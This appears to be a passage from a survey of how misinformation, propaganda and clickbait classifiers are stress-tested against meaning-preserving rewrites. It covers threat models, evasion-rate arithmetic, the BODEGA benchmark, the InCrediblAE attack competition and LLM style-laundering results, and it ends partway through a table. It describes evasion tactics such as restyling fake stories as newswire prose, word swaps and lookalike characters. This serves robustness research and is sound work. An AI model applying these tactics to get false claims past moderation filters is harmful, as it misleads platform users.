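# Rewriting misleading text to evade misinformation and clickbait classifiers: how it is tested, how often it works and which defences help

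## What misinformation and clickbait classifiers learn, and why wording can mislead them

Online platforms use text classifiers to find posts and articles that may mislead their users. A classifier takes a text and returns a label, such as "misleading" or "acceptable". *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes two usual uses for these classifiers, either as a first filter before human moderation or as automatic detectors on their own. Many classifiers label a text by its wording alone, without checking its claims against other sources. A *claim-preserving rewrite* makes the same factual claim as the original text in different words, tone or style. The publisher of a false story may use one to get past a classifier, so whoever runs the classifier should test it with such rewrites first.

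### What the labels mean

In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) use *misinformation* to mean false or misleading information, regardless of intent. *Fake news* is a narrower term. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) defines it as a news article that is "intentionally and verifiably false", which excludes honest mistakes, satire in its proper context, and conspiracy theories that are hard to confirm or refute.

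Propaganda does not have to be false. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) says it has two elements, an attempt to influence opinion and a purpose behind that attempt. Because a classifier cannot observe purpose, dataset builders label techniques instead. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) lists eighteen, including loaded language (words with strong emotional implications), name calling and exaggeration. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) uses fourteen. Both lists include only techniques that an annotator can recognise from the text alone.

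*Hyperpartisan* news is extremely one-sided political news. Being biased does not make it fake, as *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021) points out. The label is often based on the outlet rather than the individual article. In Przybyła and colleagues' benchmark, an article counts as hyperpartisan if journalists judged its source to be hyperpartisan.

Definitions of clickbait vary, and a clickbait headline need not be false. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto, 2025) defines clickbait as a way of writing headlines and teasers that deliberately omits part of the information so that curious readers click. One of its examples invites readers to find out the day's unofficial dollar rate in Argentina, and nothing in it is false, since the article does give the rate (145 pesos). *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media* (Hasan, Soumik and Shahid, 2026)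 also separates clickbait from falsehood, but it treats exaggeration as central alongside curiosity, whereas *Te Ahorré Un Click* does not count headlines that are merely sensational. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) holds that clickbait differs from ordinary journalism in degree, because it takes normal headline devices such as questions, emphasis and partial disclosure too far.

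These definitions determine whether a rewritten text should still be flagged. A fake story rewritten in sober prose is still fake, so a classifier that passes it has made an error. Adding the 145 pesos to the headline, however, removes the clickbait, so a classifier that then passes the headline is right. Similarly, a propaganda label that rests on loaded language no longer applies once the loaded words are removed. Counting such cases as successful evasion would treat correct classifications as errors.

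### From labelled examples to a verdict

To train a classifier, developers collect texts with known labels and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. They then test the model on texts held back from training. For a new text $x$, the model computes a score $s(x)$, and the system flags the text if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5.

Three families of model recur in the research. The oldest counts words. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives word $w$ in document $d$ the value

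$$x_w = \mathrm{tf}(w,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)},$$

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $N$ the number of documents and df the number of documents that contain the word. (Software packages vary the formula slightly.) A word that is frequent here and rare elsewhere gets a high value. Logistic regression then learns a weight $\beta_w$ for each word and turns the weighted sum into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(b+\sum_w \beta_w x_w)})$. A support vector machine takes the same inputs and looks for the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The developer can read the weights and see which words count for what. Word order, beyond short phrases, is lost.

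*Fine-tuned encoders* such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are neural networks first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text to represent each word as numbers that depend on the surrounding words. Developers then add a small output layer and train the network further on labelled examples. These models can use word order and context, but how they use them still depends on the labels.

A *zero-shot detector* is a general language model used to classify text without task-specific training. For example, in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) put the article in the prompt and asked the model whether it was real or fake news, with A or B as the possible answers.

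### Four measures and one table of counts

Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 texts, 200 of them misleading. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misleading | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 80 | 720 | 800 |

*Recall* is the share of misleading texts that the classifier catches, here 160/200, or 0.80. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are misleading, here 160/240, or 0.67. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 0.88, but a program that flagged nothing would still reach 0.80.

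If rewriting lets 60 of the 160 caught texts evade the classifier, recall drops to 0.50 and F1 to 0.53, but accuracy falls only to 0.82. Anyone who reports only accuracy on such a mix will miss most of the decline.

F1 is misleading on the test set of Hasan and colleagues, which contains only clickbait. There is no acceptable text to flag by mistake, so precision is 1 however bad the classifier is, and recall equals accuracy. A classifier that misses half the texts still has an F1 of 0.67.

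*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random misleading text a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Because AUC measures only ranking, it can stay high while recall falls sharply. If a rewrite lowers every misleading text's score from 0.9 to 0.4, and acceptable texts score 0.1, the ranking is still perfect, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the misleading texts.

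These measures make it possible to compare the families, at least for clickbait. *Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores on English headlines of 0.83 for TF-IDF with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), 0.84 for a publicly available fine-tuned RoBERTa, 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini with no examples in the prompt, and 0.84 for Gemini-3 Flash with a few. Mordecki and colleagues found a much wider spread on Spanish news tweets, with 0.61 for TF-IDF with boosted decision trees, 0.84 for a fine-tuned Spanish BERT and 0.37 for GPT-4. A rule that flagged anything with a question mark scored 0.41. The GPT-4 prompt asked only whether the headline was clickbait, without defining the term, so the model's answers were scored against labels based on a stricter definition than its own.

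Counting words may have worked so much better on the English data partly because of how the headlines were collected, though the datasets also differ in language, size and definition of clickbait. One of the English sources draws on BuzzFeed, Upworthy and ViralNova. Mordecki and colleagues warn about datasets that take their clickbait from notorious sites and the rest from reputable ones, because the two groups then also differ in topic and house style, and a model can tell them apart without learning anything about clickbait.

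### Why style becomes a shortcut

Fake-news data have the same flaw. An expert needs considerable time to check one article, whereas rating an outlet once provides labels for everything it publishes. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of an accurate Daily Mail report on a lawsuit that was labelled "unreliable" because of its outlet. They also trained RoBERTa on a dataset labelled by outlet. Its accuracy was 96.94% when articles were split randomly between training and test, but averaged 80.36% when none of the test outlets appeared in the training data, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points over five runs. Logistic regression on headlines fell from 77.45% to 67.18%, where guessing would give 50%.

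So a good part of the first figure came from recognising publishers. The experiment does not isolate tone, since publishers also differ in their subjects and stock phrases. In another dataset, FakeNewsNet, the words that counted most towards "unreliable" were mainly celebrity names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", so a model trained on it learns partly to recognise gossip.

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) tested whether writing style can be used to detect hyperpartisan and fake news. It used stylometry, the statistical analysis of style through features such as common function words, readability and character sequences. The dataset contained 1,627 articles from nine publishers, each individually fact-checked by BuzzFeed journalists, and the classifiers were trained and tested on different publishers. Style distinguished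 hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78. Within the hyperpartisan press, the best F1 for distinguishing fake from real articles was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 that labelling every article fake would have scored.

But 97% of the fake articles came from hyperpartisan publishers, so a detector of partisan style will catch many fakes in a mixed collection and appear to detect falsehood. It will also flag many articles that are mostly true, the rating the journalists gave to 458 of the 801 hyperpartisan articles.

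Researchers call a cue like this a *shortcut* because it correlates with the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the text is true. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts by changing how cues and labels were paired between training and test. For instance, subjective texts might be mostly false in training but mostly true in the test. On Twitter16, a rumour dataset, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 88.2% in an ordinary split to 41.2% when the pairing of style and label was changed. But across all sixteen datasets, changing the style pairing lowered accuracy on eight, left it unchanged on five and raised it on three.

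They also had a language model rewrite texts in a formal or informal tone to create the shortcut deliberately. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. A score that far below chance means that the model had learned to classify by tone, and that tone pointed to the wrong label in the test texts. The accuracy of two prompted language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, hardly changed, but at 58.8% and 53.9% it had little room to fall. The test was designed as a worst case, so it doesn't estimate how often a rewrite gets past a working filter, but it does show that a classifier will learn an easy cue if the training data contain one.

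Models used zero-shot, without training for the task, also depend on style. Singh and colleagues tested three open models of seven to eight billion parameters this way on three fake-news datasets. Sensational or emotional rewrites cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value, and the models' confidence in their wrong answers stayed high. Objective and neutral rewrites did little harm to the match between confidence and accuracy. This does not show that the models handle neutrally worded fake news well, because the researchers restyled both true and false articles and did not break the errors down by class. They also cannot yet say whether sensational prose would impair these models on any task or only on fake-news detection.

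An invented example shows what is at stake. Assume that the town of Norvale exists and that the following is untrue:

> SHOCKING! Heartless Norvale council SECRETLY pulped 40,000 library books last month, just to squeeze in a trendy café!

A newswire version might run:

> Norvale's council pulped 40,000 library books last month to make room for a café, without informing the public.

The rewrite keeps the council, the number, the act, the date, the motive and the secrecy, and a fact-checker would reject both versions. It removes the capitals, the exclamation marks, the name-calling ("heartless"), the loaded "shocking" and the sneer in "just to squeeze in a trendy café". In a word-count model, any weight given to "shocking" and "heartless" no longer contributes to the score. For an encoder trained on tabloids and agency copy, the new sentence resembles the agency copy. The rewriter must not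 add "according to council records", which would sound even more like a news agency but would be a second false claim.

### The first attacks, and two neighbouring problems

Potthast and colleagues thought that writers had little control over their style and would find it hard to manipulate consistently. Early attackers left style alone. In January 2019 Zhou, Guan and colleagues, in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, took true articles that Fakebox, a commercial detector, had accepted, and falsified them by hand. Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout one article changed its score by 0.0073. Swapping the roles in a sentence, so that a gangster shot a policeman instead of the reverse, did not change the score. Splicing two unrelated articles together produced a higher score than either had alone.

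These are single cases and give no success rate. The same paper has firmer evidence of the opposite error, from tests on unaltered news. Of 3,171 real articles, Fakebox labelled 1,477 biased and only 1,159 impartial. Many of the rejected articles were true but informally written.

Large language models then made the missing half of the experiment easy to run. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) used a one-line prompt to have a model rewrite false articles in the style of CNN while keeping their content. Together with tabloid-style rewrites of real news, this lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to 38 points. Wei and colleagues classify such rewriting as "content camouflage".

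Other attacks change only a word or a few characters. Przybyła and colleagues describe a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" that a classifier labelled propaganda with 94.76% certainty. After 26 attempts, an automatic attacker replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the label flipped, with 54.65% certainty. An attacker who changes characters might write "ca||" for "call". Such edits exploit weak spots in how one model handles particular words. They don't change the tone of the sentence, so a classifier that resists them may still fail on the Norvale newswire version.

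Rewriting a text to hide that a machine wrote it is a separate problem, because it targets a detector of authorship. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that stylometry can help to establish where a text came from but cannot tell honest uses of a language model from deceptive ones, because the model writes in much the same style either way. An AI-text detector should therefore flag a machine-written weather report even if it is accurate, and pass a hoax written by a person.

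## Setting up a fair test: the attacker's means, preserved meaning and the score

Anyone testing a classifier has to assume a particular attacker, an assumption security researchers call the *threat model*. It specifies what the attacker knows about the target classifier (the detector under test), how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success. Tests of the same classifier can give very different figures if they assume different attackers, so testers should settle these points before rewriting any text and publish them with the results.

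### What the attacker sees

A *white-box* attacker has the classifier's parameters and can calculate which words contribute most to its score. A *black-box* attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, and scores are much more useful than labels. Suppose a misleading text scores 0.95, and replacing one word lowers the score to 0.80. The classifier still flags the text, but an attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped, keeps it and looks for another. An attacker who sees only labels sees "misleading" both times and has to guess whether the change helped. Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025), in *CAMOUFLAGE*, assume an attacker who sees only labels, because they consider access to scores unrealistic for systems in use.

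Przybyła and colleagues took a middle position, which they call *grey-box*, for their benchmark BODEGA. The attacker knows the classifier's general design, has its training data and receives a score for every text submitted, but never sees the parameters. The researchers argue that platforms rarely publish their models, but an attacker can often guess the design because so many developers build on the same few pretrained models. They admit that giving the attacker scores is generous, since platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation.

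At the other end, Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, gives the attacker no feedback. The attacker sends each fake article to a commercial language model once, with a generic prompt, and publishes whatever comes back. Mehdiyev describes this as the minimum threat, the cheapest attack a content farm could make. A labels-only test most closely matches a platform whose users learn only whether a post stayed up, while a test with scores shows how much worse evasion would get if the scores leaked.

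### How many attempts

The *query budget* is the number of times an attacker may submit a text and see the classifier's output. It has a large effect even without a clever search method. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of ten would pass is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Real attempts on one text are not independent, because some texts are harder to get past the classifier than others, so the gain is usually smaller.

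BODEGA sets no limit on queries and records the average number used. Good attacks needed fewer than 60 queries per text for single sentences and just over 100 for short factual claims. News articles and Twitter threads took several hundred to several thousand. Bethany and colleagues allowed ten queries, on the grounds that commercial systems rate-limit requests and charge for each one.

*EvoHarmBench* (2026), which tested content-moderation systems with repeated rewriting, found that success typically rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Testing only one rewrite per text will therefore miss much of what a patient attacker can do, though a modest number of rounds may find most of it. It makes sense to report the evasion rate at several budgets, such as after one, five, ten and fifty queries, so that readers can pick the one that fits their system.

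A strict limit on queries protects a classifier less if the attacker knows what data its developers used. Przybyła and colleagues point out that such an attacker can train a copy of the classifier, query the copy as often as necessary and submit only the finished text to the real one.

### Which texts to rewrite

In an *untargeted* attack, any change in the classifier's decision counts as a success, even if it newly flags a real article or catches a fake one it had missed. A *targeted* attack starts only from misleading texts that the classifier caught and succeeds if the altered versions pass, which is what the publisher of a false story wants. Targeted scores can be higher or lower than untargeted ones, so one can't be converted into the other. Against BERT, the best BODEGA score on rumours was 0.20 untargeted and 0.39 targeted, while on fact checking it was 0.53 untargeted and 0.41 targeted.

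Some tests rewrite both false and real articles. Singh and colleagues used test sets in which false articles imitate CNN or the New York Times and real ones imitate the National Enquirer or The Sun. The most damaging of these sets cut accuracy to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model and dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many fakes got through. With 100 fake and 100 real articles, an accuracy of 35% means 70 correct verdicts. The model may have caught no fakes and passed 70 real articles, or caught 70 fakes and passed no real articles. Telling these cases apart requires separate results for fake and real articles, which Singh and colleagues did not report.

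Totals can hide changes within a single class too. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested language models on 50 real entertainment articles and on versions rewritten as harder news. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly labelled five of the original articles fake. After the rewriting, it cleared three of those five and flagged three others, so the total stayed at five.

Rewriting only the misleading texts can make a detector look more robust than it is, because it can tell the classes apart by recognising machine-written prose. *Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (2026) trained seven detectors on three datasets, and they looked robust when tested on untouched real articles against fakes rewritten by language models. When the researchers passed the real articles through the same language models, AUC on the WELFake dataset fell from about 99% to about 62%. The effect was mild on IFND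 and close to zero on GossipCop.

A classifier that catches every rewritten fake may just be flagging AI-written text, in which case it would also flag honest newspaper articles edited with a language model. A tester can check for this with two runs. In the main run, the tester rewrites only the misleading texts, as an attacker would. In the control run, the tester puts acceptable texts through the same model and prompt and counts how many the classifier now flags.

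### The evasion rate, recall and F1

The *evasion rate* is the share of misleading texts caught before rewriting that pass after it. Write $f(x)=1$ if the classifier flags text $x$, and $x'$ for a claim-preserving rewrite of $x$. Counting only misleading texts,

$$E=\frac{\#\{x: f(x)=1 \text{ and } f(x')=0\}}{\#\{x: f(x)=1\}}.$$

Say a test set has 1,000 misleading texts and the classifier catches 930 of them, a recall of 93.0%. After rewriting, 186 of the 930 pass, so the evasion rate $E$ is 186/930, or 20%. The classifier still catches 744 texts, so recall falls to 74.4%, which is the old recall multiplied by $1-E$. This assumes that the 70 texts it originally missed still pass, which is reasonable because an attacker has no reason to rewrite a text that already passes. If the tester rewrites them anyway, the classifier may catch some, which would make recall a little higher.

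The score depends on which texts are counted. Dividing the 186 by all 1,000 texts gives 18.6%. Counting every misleading text that passes gives 256, or 25.6%, but that includes 70 the classifier would have missed without the attack.

A larger test also measures the evasion rate more precisely. With 930 caught texts, an evasion rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 23% (by the Wilson method, which Singh and colleagues also use). With 90 caught texts, the interval is 13% to 29%. Four rewrites of the same article share a subject and a claim, so Singh and colleagues use the number of original articles, not rewrites, as the sample size.

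Many papers report only F1. If precision is 1, F1 depends on recall $R$ alone, and the formula can be turned round:

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

In the example, recall falls by 18.6 points and the number of missed texts rises from 70 to 256, but F1 falls by only 11 points, from 0.964 to 0.853. F1 falls less because a drop in recall from $R$ to $R'$ lowers it by $2(R-R')/\big((1+R)(1+R')\big)$. This is smaller than the drop in recall whenever $(1+R)(1+R')$ is greater than 2, which is true for a starting recall of 0.93 until recall reaches about 0.04. Near the top of the scale, F1 falls by only about half a point for each point of recall lost.

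When precision $P$ is below 1, recall is $R=F_1P/(2P-F_1)$. For a given F1, recall is lowest when $P$ is 1, so the simpler formula gives the lowest recall that fits a published F1. For example, an F1 of 0.75 means that recall is at least 0.60. If precision was 0.80, recall was 0.71.

### A text that passes may not have evaded anything

The formula counts only claim-preserving rewrites, so someone has to check that each rewrite keeps the original claim. Language models often tone down what they rewrite. A model asked to restyle the invented Norvale story about 40,000 pulped library books might return "Norvale's council removed some old books from its library last month." That could well be true of any town with a library, so a classifier that passes it has not made an error. Mehdiyev likewise argues that if the model softens a lie into something close to the truth, it has partly corrected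 the article, and the detector has not failed.

Testers can handle such cases in two ways. Suppose judges find that 93 of the 930 rewrites changed the claim, and that 36 of these were among the 186 that passed. That leaves 150 real evasions. If the tester counts the altered texts as failed attacks, the evasion rate is 150/930, or 16.1%, which measures how often this way of rewriting works for the attacker. If the tester removes them, the rate is 150/837, or 17.9%, which measures how often faithful rewrites get past the classifier. The second rate is better for comparing classifiers, provided that all of them are tested on the same set of texts.

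### BODEGA: one score for evasion and similarity

BODEGA tries to automate the check on meaning. It has four tasks, each with about 400 texts to attack. In the hyperpartisan-news task, the classifier gets a whole article, and the label depends on the outlet. In the propaganda task, it gets one sentence and predicts whether the sentence contains any of 14 propaganda techniques. In the fact-checking task, it gets a claim and sentences from Wikipedia that support or refute it, so here the classifier has evidence to compare with the claim. In the rumour-detection task, it trains on Twitter threads about other events and is then tested on threads, replies included, about the 2015 attack on Charlie Hebdo.

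Przybyła and colleagues trained four target classifiers for each task. One was a BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads text in both directions, trained without pretraining. The others were a fine-tuned BERT and two fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Google's open language model, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They attacked each classifier with eight existing methods. Six replace words, one changes characters, and one, SCPN, paraphrases whole sentences.

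The score for one text is a product,

$$\text{BODEGA}=C\times S\times L.$$

$C$ is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 otherwise. $S$ is semantic similarity, which a trained model called BLEURT estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. $L$ is character similarity, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. The score for an attack is the average over all texts.

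This score favours small edits over full rewrites. A small edit that changes the decision, with a semantic similarity of 0.8 and a character similarity of 0.9, scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A full rewrite that also changes the decision and preserves the meaning equally well, but shares few characters with the original, might score 1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Both are equally useful to the publisher of a false story, because the claim survives and the text gets past the classifier. Character similarity is useful for judging edits that readers should not notice, but it penalises style attacks for replacing most of the wording, which they are meant to do.

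The penalty can reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), a version of the attack that changed 56% of decisions scored 0.16, while a version that changed 39% with lighter edits scored 0.23. SCPN, a paraphraser from 2018, changed 82% of decisions on hyperpartisan news and scored 0.00, with a character similarity of 0.02. But its semantic similarity was only 0.09, so it would have scored badly even without the character term. That low semantic similarity may again be partly due to the method, because BODEGA pairs sentences by their spelling before BLEURT compares them, and it could easily pair the wrong ones after a thorough rewrite. SCPN is also too old for its results to be much evidence of what a current language model can do.

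These are the best scores that any of the eight methods reached in targeted attacks. Higher means that the classifier is more vulnerable.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM is the weakest throughout. Among the pretrained models, the larger ones were generally no more robust. On fact checking, the larger Gemma has a better F1 than BERT on ordinary texts (0.97 against 0.94), yet the best attack on it scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. The large exception is hyperpartisan news, where the larger Gemma is clearly the hardest to attack. Przybyła and colleagues do not know why robustness does not increase with size.

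None of these numbers is an evasion rate. The 0.57 for BERT on hyperpartisan news comes from an attack that changed 95% of the decisions, with a semantic similarity of 0.62 and a character similarity of 0.96. Reading it as "a bit more than half get through" would greatly understate how often the attack succeeded. BODEGA's separate figure for changed decisions is the better measure. In a targeted attack, it equals the evasion rate before any check on the claim.

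The automatic check can give high scores to rewrites that change the meaning. Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring rewrites in each task, all from BERT-ATTACK (a word-replacement method) against the BiLSTM. Of these 80, 14 had changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight were rumours, five were fact-checking claims, one was a hyperpartisan article and none were propaganda sentences. Changing a word affects a long article less than a one-sentence claim, because the rest of the article repeats the message. In one case the attack changed the year in "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film" to 1987. The evidence still gave 1986, so the claim had become false and the classifier was right to change its verdict, yet the two versions are 98% identical by characters. Because these were the highest-scoring examples, the share of claims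 with changed meaning is probably higher among ordinary rewrites.

### InCrediblAE: what people made of the winning attacks

In 2024 the same group opened the benchmark to outside teams in a competition called InCrediblAE, part of the CLEF evaluation conference (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). The organisers kept BODEGA's four tasks and added a fifth, detecting tweets that support known false claims about COVID-19. Each task had three target classifiers. The teams could study two of them, a BiLSTM and a BERT, from the start. A week before the deadline they received the third, a surprise RoBERTa that the organisers had trained partly on rewrites from BERT-ATTACK. The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score across all 15 combinations of task and classifier.

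Six teams took part. OpenFact won with a score of 0.746, followed by TextTrojaners (0.707), TurQUaz (0.486), Palöri (0.478), MMU_NLP (0.385) and SINAI (0.351). BERT-ATTACK, which the organisers ran for comparison, scored 0.426. The surprise model, RoBERTa, had been trained on BERT-ATTACK and resisted it better than BERT did. On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK changed 70% of BERT's decisions but only 32% of RoBERTa's. OpenFact's attack still changed 93% of RoBERTa's decisions.

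The ranking did not take into account the number of queries each attack used. TextTrojaners needed an average of 15,458 queries per thread for rumours against the RoBERTa model, and few real systems would let one user submit the same thread that many times. OpenFact did not report its query numbers.

The organisers then drew 100 successful rewrites from each team, all from fact checking against the RoBERTa model, and asked two annotators whether each one preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third annotator settled disagreements. The table shows their verdicts beside the automatic scores for the same scenario. The last column is the share of decisions changed multiplied by the share of rewrites that kept their meaning, which gives a rough estimate of how often the attack really worked.

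| Team | Decisions changed | Semantic similarity (BLEURT) | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to people | Changed and kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

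The two leaders changed the claim in about nine cases out of ten. OpenFact's rewrites often altered dates and places. TextTrojaners chose replacement words that suited the context, whether or not they kept the meaning, and sometimes deleted words. SINAI and MMU_NLP did well with human readers because they swapped characters for lookalikes, such as "1" for "l", so the sentence looks the same. TurQUaz relied partly on splitting words with spaces, which left some sentences unintelligible.

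A team that works towards the score can easily arrive at such rewrites. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) loosened BERT-ATTACK's threshold for substitute words and doubled the number of candidates, which raised the BODEGA score in 14 of the 15 scenarios. In attacks on a BERT propaganda classifier, for example, the share of changed decisions rose from 69% to 80%, while semantic similarity fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. The score hardly reflected that the new substitutes were less related to the original words.

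Fact checking is the hardest case for preserving meaning, as the organisers say, and OpenFact's results would probably look better on long news articles, where one altered date may not matter. The annotators also judged only meaning, and readers might still distrust a post full of odd letters. The competition provides little evidence about style attacks, because the successful entries changed words and characters but not tone. TurQUaz tried paraphrasing the texts with Llama 3 and Mistral, but this did worse than its character edits on a score that penalises paraphrasing.

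### Measuring whether the claim survived

BERTScore is a common automatic measure of preserved meaning. It uses an encoder to turn each word of both texts into a vector, matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages these similarities. It works well with synonyms and different word order. But a changed year or a missing "not" affects only one or two matches out of many, so the average stays high even though the meaning has changed.

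BLEURT should do better here because its developers trained it to rate sentence similarity partly on artificial examples that include contradictions. Przybyła and colleagues chose it for BODEGA for this reason, but when they also tried BERTScore and another encoder-based measure, they found no decisive evidence that any of the three was superior. In InCrediblAE, BLEURT gave TextTrojaners a higher similarity score than MMU_NLP (0.84 against 0.78), although people accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' rewrites and 96% of MMU_NLP's. Averaging probably contributes to this, since the score in the fact-checking task covers the evidence as well as the claim, and unchanged evidence can make up for a ruined claim. Testers who use BLEURT should apply it to the sentence that carries the claim. Even then, no similarity threshold can guarantee that the claim is intact.

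Comparing names, numbers and dates is cruder than using similarity scores, but it catches errors that those scores miss. In the study of entertainment news, the rewrites kept an average of 52.5% of the originals' named entities (people, places, organisations and so on). Some of the missing entities may have been incidental, but losing so many is a good reason to check whether the rewrites still report the same events.

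People are the best available judges of whether a rewrite preserves meaning, though they disagree more than one might expect. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers compared claims with a language model's rewrites, which were meant to keep the meaning the same. The researchers didn't know which kind of rewrite they were looking at. They found the meaning preserved in only 81.8% of 391 judgements, with rates from 74.5% to 90.0% depending on the kind of rewrite.

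Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In InCrediblAE, kappa was 0.52, which indicates moderate agreement. Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer is much more common than the others. If two annotators each say "preserved" 83% of the time, their expected chance agreement is $0.83^2+0.17^2$, or 0.72. If they actually agree in 80% of cases, kappa is only 0.29, whereas the same 80% would give 0.60 if their answers were evenly split. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* therefore also reports AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and would be 0.72 in this example. A tester should publish the raw agreement alongside either coefficient.

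Language models can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, and Mehdiyev used a majority vote of three. However, they can miss a change that turns a rumour into a fact. *FACTWASH* (2026) studied this problem in the notes that an AI system writes to its memory. A language-model judge was almost always right when it flagged a note as likely to mislead a later reader, but it missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human had flagged, explaining that the note captured the "core fact". A larger model missed fewer but still missed some. The test covered one set of instructions and two models, so better instructions might help.

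The same thing can happen with a rewritten news story. "Residents claim that the council pulped the books" and "The council pulped the books" share a core fact, but the first may be true while the second is false. A human or machine judge should therefore check separately whether the rewrite keeps the same claim, certainty and attribution. For propaganda and clickbait, the judge should also check whether the label still applies.

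These checks work best in combination. Bethany and colleagues accept a rewrite only if it reaches a minimum similarity, passes a yes-or-no check on its central assertion and reads coherently, and they then run a human evaluation. When time is limited, the rewrites that got past the classifier deserve the most attention, because only they can inflate the evasion rate. Annotators should not know the classifier's output. If they read a random 100 of the 186 rewrites that got past the classifier and find the claim intact in 90, the estimated evasion rate falls from 20% to 18%, because rewrites that lost the claim count as failed attacks.

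## One rewrite per article: measured losses on fake news

In the simplest attack, the attacker asks a language model for one rewrite and publishes whatever it returns, without feedback from the detector. Studies of this attack report very different losses. Some detectors lost less than one point of F1, while others ended up wrong more often than right. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

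### Fake news as CNN, real news as the National Enquirer

The most quoted figure, a loss of up to 38 F1 points, comes from Wu and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, each test article with the instruction "Rewrite the following article using the style of" and a publisher's name. They named CNN for fake articles and the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, for real ones. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later studies still reuse the articles it rewrote.

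Each of the three datasets is half fake and half real. PolitiFact has 450 articles, mostly on politics, and GossipCop has 7,916 on celebrities. Labeled Unreliable News (LUN) has 7,500, and its unreliable half is satire, hoaxes and propaganda in equal parts. Wu and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset for testing, which is only 90 articles for PolitiFact. They trained ten of their 13 detectors on the same dataset they tested them on, and the other three were general language models used zero-shot. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real articles.

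| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
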